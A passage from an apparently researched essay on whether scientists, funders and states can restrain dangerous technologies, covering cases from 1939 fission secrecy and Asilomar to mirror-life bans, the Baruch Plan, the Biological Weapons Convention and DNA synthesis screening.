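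In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, in separate teams at Columbia University, both found that fission released neutrons. They sent their papers to the Physical Review but asked the editor to hold them. Fermi disliked the secrecy but went along with it. In Britain, Patrick Blackett expected the journals to cooperate. But Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had already published the same finding in Nature on 18 March, and in early April they refused to withhold their next results. They said the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the press already had word of related American work. The Physical Review then published the Columbia papers, and on 22 April the French team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. That same week, two groups of German scientists wrote to their government about possible uses of uranium.

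Szilard needed only perhaps a dozen teams to agree not to publish, but he needed all of them, and nobody could punish a team that published anyway. If each of twelve teams is 90 percent likely to stay silent, the chance that all twelve do is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. The 90 percent is an invented figure, and a generous one for people competing to be first.

A second attempt in 1940 went better. War had begun in Europe, and the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on fission before American journals printed them. The Physical Review recorded the date it received each withheld paper and printed many of them after the war, so authors still got credit despite the delay. Some results still got out. In June 1940 the journal published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British scientists protested.

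Fermi's team withheld its finding that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and this may have mattered a great deal. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the project. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he noticed that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. By then the United States government had taken over the secrecy and replaced the physicists' promise, which had lasted about two years, with law.

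### One physicist leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, Rees's model of a responsible scientist, left the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944, after learning that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build a bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not persuade them at the time.

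The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and tested a bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left. Leaving kept him from taking further part in something he thought wrong, and it gave him authority in his later campaigns for disarmament. It did nothing to stop the bomb, because the project could easily do without him. Scientists who abstain can delay a technology only if they are hard to replace or if enough others follow.

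### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment in 1971 after colleagues warned him of the danger. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, writing as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

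Dozens of laboratories could probably have done this work, and nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. It lasted only seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to replace it with safety rules that matched containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and still prohibited a few experiments. Lawyers at the meeting had warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, which helped to make them take the risks seriously. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was soon using the same techniques in a secret weapons programme.

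The rules became enforceable in June 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on them. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grants. Companies were free to ignore them, although most said they complied. The first serious breach came in 1977 from a race for a valuable result, the cloning of the rat gene for insulin. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and lost research grants as a result.

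Asilomar combined a short pause that depended on scientists keeping their word with longer-lasting guidelines enforced through research funding. The NIH relaxed these guidelines from the late 1970s as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than feared. This made compliance easier, since researchers could expect restrictions to loosen if the evidence allowed.

### Transmissible bird flu

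H5N1 influenza has killed about half the people with confirmed infections but does not spread easily between humans. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a version that spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave the details out of their papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days.

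The pause lasted a year. Only a few laboratories had the skill and high-security facilities for the work, and the signatories included the field's leaders. Meanwhile the board reversed its advice and both papers appeared in full, so the pause held back new experiments but did not contain the knowledge that had caused the alarm. The researchers ended it in January 2013, arguing that the work was urgent for public health and that several countries had decided how to conduct it safely. They asked colleagues elsewhere, including those with American funding, to wait for their governments.

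This weakens the claim that small groups restrain themselves well, because only people whose careers depended on the work decided when the pause had served its purpose and could end. The US government started the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of individual projects, and the reviewers later approved further work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

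### Edited children

Changes to the genes of an embryo pass to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies accepted that clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions. The two statements were compatible, but an ambitious scientist could still decide that he had met their conditions.

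He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had simple ways to prevent an HIV-positive father from infecting his children. The editing technique, CRISPR, is cheap, and thousands of fertility clinics can transfer an embryo. Joy had relied on colleagues to blow the whistle. Several scientists in the United States knew of He's plans, and some advised against them, but none made them public.

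Chinese guidelines already prohibited what He Jiankui did but set out no clear punishment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Two collaborators received lesser sentences. China then added a specific offence to its criminal law, in force since March 2021. The scientific consensus had lasted about three years before one team broke it. The prison sentence probably deters others in China, but three children with altered genes had already been born by the time it was imposed.

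### Mirror life: the goal and the alarm

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed nucleotides. Mirror life would reverse this handedness, or chirality, in every molecule that has it. Existing life cannot evolve into mirror life, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, but scientists might eventually build it in a laboratory.

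Until recently, research funders saw making mirror cells as an attractive challenge. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that hoped to design, build and safely deploy them. Chinese and European funders supported related projects. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) of The New York Times that a mirror cell would have been a second tree of life.

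In 1992 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that normal life would be unable to attack mirror organisms, but for three decades nobody studied the danger thoroughly. The push to do so came partly from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. According to Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a member of its biosecurity group suggested looking into the danger. From 2019 Open Philanthropy funded biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

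In December 2024, 38 scientists said that nobody should create mirror life. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, and that some had long hoped to make such bacteria. These researchers' alarm is more credible because they were arguing against their own ambitions. They are also a rare example of people giving up a goal before reaching it, as Joy had hoped scientists would.

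### Why a mirror bacterium might be dangerous

A mirror bacterium could not use many natural nutrients because they have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on these alone. Adamala and colleagues conclude that a mirror version of such a bacterium could do the same, and that engineers could also enable it to digest ordinary glucose.

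Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally precedes an immune response, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply until they killed the host. This might happen in many species, because the bacteria would not need to adapt to each one. Outdoors, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

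The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They considered two precautions and found both inadequate. Engineers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error might undo this, and somebody could deliberately remove the safeguard. Doctors could develop mirror antibiotics, but nobody could treat entire ecosystems.

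The benefits of creating mirror life looked small by comparison. Mirror proteins and DNA resist breakdown in the body, which makes them promising as drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. More's objection that relinquishment gives up too much is therefore much weaker for mirror life than for all of nanotechnology or genetics.

Still, the evidence for catastrophe is indirect, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. Ireland describes simulations in which few existing antibiotics would work on one, but calls the evidence about the immune system less certain. Ordinary cells carry sugars called glycans, which vary in handedness between species and help the immune system distinguish harmless cells from harmful ones. The immune system might therefore recognise a mirror bacterium by its glycans. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British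 think tank, wants laboratories to test this with mirror molecules, without building a cell.

### What the scientists asked for

Adamala and colleagues recommended against permitting or funding research that aims to create mirror bacteria. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and considering new laws. They opposed new restrictions on research into mirror molecules for other purposes and wanted most work on synthetic cells of normal handedness to continue.

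This is close to the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil had proposed. The extra restrictions on components are meant to work so that anyone who ignored the ban would still have several difficult and expensive steps to complete. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute described themselves as passionate defenders of free inquiry who did not call for bans lightly, and presented mirror bacteria as an exception.

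Support spread quickly. In February 2025, nearly 100 people signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar, held 50 years after the original conference. The statement said that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Researchers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist still pursuing mirror life as a long-term goal. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

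Further meetings took place in Paris, Manchester and the United States. More than 125 people attended one hosted by two American universities, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). They discussed how to govern the science and left aside whether anyone should ever do it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which signatories of the 2024 call now convene discussions, helped pay for that meeting and asked the National Academies in Washington to hold their workshop on the subject. Agreement among the meetings is therefore less independent than their number suggests, though critics of a ban also took part in the debate.

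By 2026 the discussion had reached governments. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned of a possible catastrophe and, according to a summary from United Nations University, wanted a global forum to define "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that mirror organisms "should never be created". The British government promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks.

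A group of experts is also drafting policy recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs, including a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration and the president of a research institute in Shenzhen. Chinese participation matters because some of the most advanced work on mirror molecules is done in China.

### The dissenters

The most prominent critic is Zhu, a molecular biologist who runs one of the field's leading laboratories, at Westlake University in Hangzhou. Zhu (2025) argued in Nature against halting research on mirror-image molecules. He agreed that prohibiting dangerous organisms of either handedness should be uncontroversial, but objected to restricting basic research because of such a distant danger. He compared this to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city.

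Zhu's experience supports his view that mirror life is far off. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. It has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, and is still years from success. A living mirror cell would need hundreds or thousands of components, correctly folded and arranged. Biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made natural parts.

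He proposed treating that last achievement as a checkpoint. Once somebody had built an ordinary cell from parts, governments would still have time to legislate, because a mirror cell would be much harder to build, and they would know more by then. The proposal is safe only if the gap between the two achievements is longer than the time governments need to agree on rules and enforce them. Adamala and colleagues argue that the gap may be shorter, because a method for building an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts would also work with mirror parts, which chemists are learning to make in the meantime. Zhu replies that nobody has shown how to make all the parts. Neither side can reliably estimate the gap, and the usual estimate for mirror life, 10 to 30 years, is consistent with both positions.

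The two positions conflict in practice over the mirror ribosome. Zhu expects it to speed up drug discovery by producing mirror peptides in bulk. Fady told Ireland that he would prefer that nobody make one, though he could accept it if its makers never put it into a cell. Zhu has an obvious interest in continuing, and he declared competing interests in his article, but he could still be right about the chemistry.

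Other critics want a slower decision. *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2025) summarises a proposal by John H. Evans and four colleagues for a precautionary approach without a ban. They would set decision points for evaluating exploratory research before it goes further. Their proposal differs from the 2024 call mainly in its starting assumption. Adamala's group wants mirror organisms forbidden until evidence shows they are safe, whereas Evans's group would let research proceed in stages.

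### Has anyone made the restraint binding?

Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life. Renaissance Philanthropy announced its refusal in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Fady thought a moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life was a simple request, and he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared even that.

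On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) published the strongest measure so far, its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced the rules that resulted from the H5N1 dispute. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category.

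Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposed work falls under the definition, and a new independent body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start.

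This binds most American universities but leaves two large gaps. A company that takes no federal money faces no penalty except possible trouble getting it later, and the US government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work will take legislation. The footnote also covers only organisms. It does not name the mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins that Adamala's group wanted to prevent, so agencies will have to decide whether work on them carries a "substantial risk" of producing an organism.

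The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported in September that no government had passed a law against creating mirror life. It also described a problem with broad definitions. Of 40 projects that the US government suspended in 2025 as possible gain-of-function research, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said that the new policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive. Mirror life is one of the few items on the US government's list that are easy to recognise.

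### When self-restraint holds

Researchers' self-restraint seems to work better when few people can do the work, the agreement defines that work clearly, they lose little by waiting, and a funder or government backs the agreement.

| | Few capable people | Clear definition | Low cost of waiting | Outside backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fission papers, 1939** | Yes | Yes | No | None | Failed within weeks |
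| **Fission papers, 1940** | Yes | Mostly | Lower, since authors kept credit | Growing | Mostly held until the state took over |
| **Rotblat, 1944** | No | Yes | No, in the view of the project's leaders | The state backed the bomb | Work continued |
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | Partly | Yes | For a few months | National Academy, later NIH money | Held, then became funding rules |
| **H5N1 pause, 2012** | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partial | Held for a year |
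| **Heritable editing, 2015** | No | Partly | Not for someone seeking to be first | Weak until the prosecution | Broken in 2018 |
| **Mirror life, 2024** | Nobody yet | Organisms yes, components no | Yes for organisms | US federal funding rules, 2026 | No known breach |

The pattern fits most of the cases, but not equally well. The physicists of 1939 were few and knew exactly what they were withholding, yet they failed because each team had a reason to publish first and nothing to fear. The influenza researchers were also few, and they resumed as soon as they thought the pause had served its purpose. A small group can reach an agreement, but its members still need a reason to keep it. The recombinant DNA moratorium involved more people who could have broken it and a more valuable technology. It probably held because it was short and its end was in sight, so biologists who complied expected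 to lose only months of work.

Outside backing matters more the longer a restraint has to last. Scientists kept the 1974 moratorium voluntarily for seven months, but keeping the later rules in force for years depended on NIH grants. Funding restrains only those who need it. He Jiankui raised his own funds, and a private company could also pay for its own work on mirror life.

Seven cases are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly as several of the conditions tend to occur together. Mirror life meets more of them than any earlier case, but nobody can yet break the restraint, just as nobody could break the 14-day rule for a long time. Every condition would weaken if biologists learned to build ordinary cells from parts. More people could then do the work, components such as the mirror ribosome would be more valuable, and researchers would find it harder to say where permitted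 work ends. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe told Ireland that scientists and officials often thought self-regulation might be enough until her team took them through scenarios such as a new biological weapon. Many of the experts then judged the existing controls insufficient.

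## States as the agent of restraint: atomic control, the biological weapons ban and DNA synthesis

Unlike a scientific community or a funder, a state can compel people who refuse to cooperate. In 1946, 54 years before Joy's essay, governments debated a plan to use this power to take atomic technology out of national hands. The plan went further than anything Joy proposed, because it would have punished countries that broke its rules.

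### An owner for the world's uranium

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world could control atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was its physicist. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The group finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March.

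The consultants first considered a treaty against atomic bombs, enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs, so a peaceful programme takes a country most of the way to a weapon. Inspectors would have to know as much about the technology as the people they were inspecting. One uranium enrichment plant would need 300 of them, and they would have to check on individuals as well as instruments, including where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want such a job. They also expected suspicion to reinforce itself, since a country that thought its rival was cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

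The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. It would control all useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and science, and could build less dangerous reactors under licence. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, with additives meant to make it hard to use in a bomb.

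Ownership makes inspection easier because inspectors no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must work out what the ore is for. If only the Authority may mine it, any other mine is a violation. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how much this helps:

odds after the discovery = odds before it × P(discovery | weapons programme) / P(discovery | innocent activity)

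If countries may run their own enrichment plants, an inspector is about as likely to find one in an innocent country as in a guilty one. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, and the inspector learns almost nothing from finding a plant. If no innocent country has such a plant, the probability of finding one in an innocent country is close to zero, and a single discovery is nearly conclusive evidence of guilt. The consultants had already solved Joy's problem of telling forbidden work from permitted work by proposing that countries be barred from both and that the permitted work be done by someone else.

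Barnard and colleagues' solution depended on rich uranium deposits occurring in relatively few places, since uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. They wrote that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would pose that harder problem, and the Authority could have done nothing about it.

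The plan had a weakness even for uranium. The Authority's plants had to be on some country's territory, and that country could seize them. The consultants wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory. At best, other governments would have had a clear warning and some time to react.

### Who would disarm first?

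President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not agree to eliminate American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

Baruch kept the Authority and added sanctions. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed the offences: possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, and no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape them. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg. This automatic punishment went much further than the consultants had recommended,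 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

Baruch defended the sanctions by arguing that there would be no time for a long debate. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. But he left the negotiators to decide the penalties, which might have meant an embargo or an occupation for a small country and probably war with the Soviet Union. Bostrom's 2002 argument about pre-emption also implied war.

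The two governments disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing stocks, as the US ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported by telegram. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The United States, under the Soviet plan, would have had to destroy its bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll.

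Documents from Stalin's files suggest that no compromise on timing would have won Soviet agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose all verification. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then added international inspection to the Soviet proposal with Stalin's approval, but placed it within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American bombs either.

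The UN commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote meaningless. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, the plan was dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Authority was never created, so its fate is poor evidence about whether such a body could work and better evidence about how hard it is to set one up when a powerful country already has the weapon and another badly wants it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the attempts at atomic control from 1944 to 1951, concludes that radical plans can attract broad support when a technology is dangerous enough, but that some of that support may be cynical. In 1946 the American and Soviet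 governments both had reasons to look cooperative whether or not they expected an agreement.

### A weapon that was easy to give up

Joy's "shining example" of relinquishment came a generation later, when President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

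This was real restraint, since the United States had spent more than 25 years developing these weapons and had shown in field trials that they could work. But the country lost little by giving them up. Nixon's advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also feared, as Joy later explained, that others could copy American work. A government that believes a technology will win wars has no such reason to give it up, so the example supports a much narrower conclusion than Joy needed.

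The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It took effect in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to The Washington Times (2025). The convention allows members to keep dangerous organisms for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same culture in the same laboratory may be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend. The consultants of 1946 had tried to avoid this kind of rule. The treaty created no inspectorate. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including an investigation of itself.

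### The Soviet breach

The Soviet Union was one of three formal custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, and violated it from the start. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work while developing weapons for the military. By some estimates, the whole weapons programme employed as many as 60,000 people at dozens of sites in the late 1980s. It continued until President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in April 1992, about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention.

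Outsiders had one good chance to discover the Soviet biological weapons program earlier. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had encouraged the Nixon administration to renounce biological weapons, examined the Soviet account in the 1980s and found it plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, which showed that the spores had come through the air. Meselson had been unable to establish this without access to the city.

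The programme came to light mainly through people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. This supports Joy's belief that verification needs whistleblowers, but few of the tens of thousands of people who had worked in the programme talked. Those who did came forward late and had to leave their country to do so. American and British teams then visited some of the civilian institutes, but Russia never let them into its military biological laboratories.

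The United States also had a breach, though it was far smaller than the Soviet programme. In 1975 Senate investigators found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. The case shows that parts of a government may not obey their own president's order.

A government committed the largest known violation of the biological weapons ban, although people who argue for state control usually assume that states will police scientists. Governments are also unusually able to hide what they do, because they can classify laboratories, refuse visas to inspectors and imprison employees who talk. Any scheme that relies on states must therefore include a way for states to check one another.

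The treaty may still have done much good. The independent analyst Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. The size of that part is hard to know, because the military drawbacks that persuaded Nixon would have put off other governments too.

### Verification talks since 2001

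In the 1990s the member states began negotiating a legally binding protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose trade secrets and defensive research. Meeting the first objection would have worsened the second, because inspectors who saw enough to catch a cheat would also see more secrets. That September The New York Times revealed secret American biodefence projects, including a test model of a Soviet germ bomb, and some arms control experts thought this work broke the treaty or came close to doing so.

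The subject returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members created a working group on strengthening the convention. In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel 2025) urged member states to use the political opening and worry less about the details of the proposal. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan with the speech. AI might help analysts compare a country's declarations with its trade and publications, but it cannot show them what happens inside a laboratory that inspectors may not enter.

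Members already exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. By December 2025 they had filed a record 117 for that year, according to CBW Events (2025), so more than a third had filed none. Nobody has the authority to check the declarations on site.

By the end of August 2026 the working group had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of its draft report. The rest included some of the hardest questions. The American delegation had queried the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the draft in recent sessions. The group works by consensus, so any one of these countries can block the result. The ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". The final session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's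 *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, and a review conference will follow in 2027.

Thirty-five years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the members still have not agreed on what to negotiate. The draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, along with bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation. Even if the members adopt all of it in December, it would not start inspections.

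### Counting plutonium and counting germs

Other dangerous technologies do have inspectors. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate that Rees took as his model, began work in 1957 and checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. It is much weaker than Baruch's Authority because it owns no mines or plants, but it can still do useful work because nuclear material can be weighed.

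For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

*M* = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect, *M* would be zero unless somebody had removed material. The IAEA tries to detect a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly the amount a country would need to make one bomb. Detecting such a loss is realistic in a small plant, but in one that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Inspectors therefore use cameras and seals as well as accounts. The consultants of 1946 foresaw this difficulty, which was one reason they wanted the Authority to run such plants itself.

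The same calculation is useless for a living organism. One bacterium becomes more than a billion after 30 doublings, so a missing sample leaves no lasting gap in the stock. A laboratory can also quickly grow a large culture from a small one and destroy it before inspectors arrive.

Nuclear technology is also separate from most of the economy. An inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or its medical industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet bloc inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they found the risk tolerable, partly because inspections would also reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Biotechnology is used in medicine, farming and food production, so a thorough inspection would expose the secrets of several industries.

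Chemical weapons fall in between, because the peaceful chemical industry is enormous but an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent and somewhere to make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires countries to declare their stocks and the plants that handle listed chemicals. Its inspectors watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents, the last of them in the United States in July 2023. Members can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site at short notice. None has done so, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse one another even when a treaty allows it.

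| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarcest input** | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Certain precursor chemicals, in quantity | Skill, and sometimes the organism or its DNA |
| **Routine international inspections** | Yes | Yes, of declared sites | None |
| **What an inspector can measure** | Kilograms of material | Tonnes of agent and precursors | No quantity that stays fixed |
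| **A government that cheated** | Iraq, before 1991 | Syria, after joining in 2013 | Soviet Union, until 1992 |

Iraq hid much of its nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities, and the agency gained wider powers as a result. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet investigators for the chemical weapons inspectorate concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017. Verification worked in North Korea, where IAEA inspectors found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their findings, but other governments could not make it comply, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The North Korean case supports Baruch's view that punishment was central to atomic control.

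### Screening DNA orders

Biology has at least one point where control is practical, the purchase of synthetic DNA. Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company, which builds it chemically from a sequence they send. The Edmonton team that recreated horsepox bought its DNA this way. There are far fewer companies than customers, so a government can influence many laboratories by regulating a few firms. Bostrom included such regulation among his modest first steps. It is far less intrusive than his freedom tags because the firms examine only orders and customers.

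Companies screen both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist judges whether the match matters, since dangerous and harmless organisms share many ordinary genes. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists and whether the order makes sense for its work, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that nobody else should have. The company can then ask for more information, refuse the order or report it to the authorities.

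Companies began screening orders voluntarily. Several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members agree to common screening rules and say they represent about 80 percent of the market. That figure overstates the protection, because someone with bad intentions can look for a supplier outside the consortium. Screening also costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut its more careful competitors. A legal requirement would remove this advantage, which is why many of the companies that already screen support one.

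At the start of 2026, no law in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union required every DNA supplier to screen its orders. Laws on dangerous pathogens and exports covered some sequences, but screening otherwise depended on guidance, funding conditions and goodwill.

- **United States.** A 2024 federal framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would make screening a legal duty for suppliers.
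- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. Following it is voluntary.
- **European Union.** In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. It cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states approve it.

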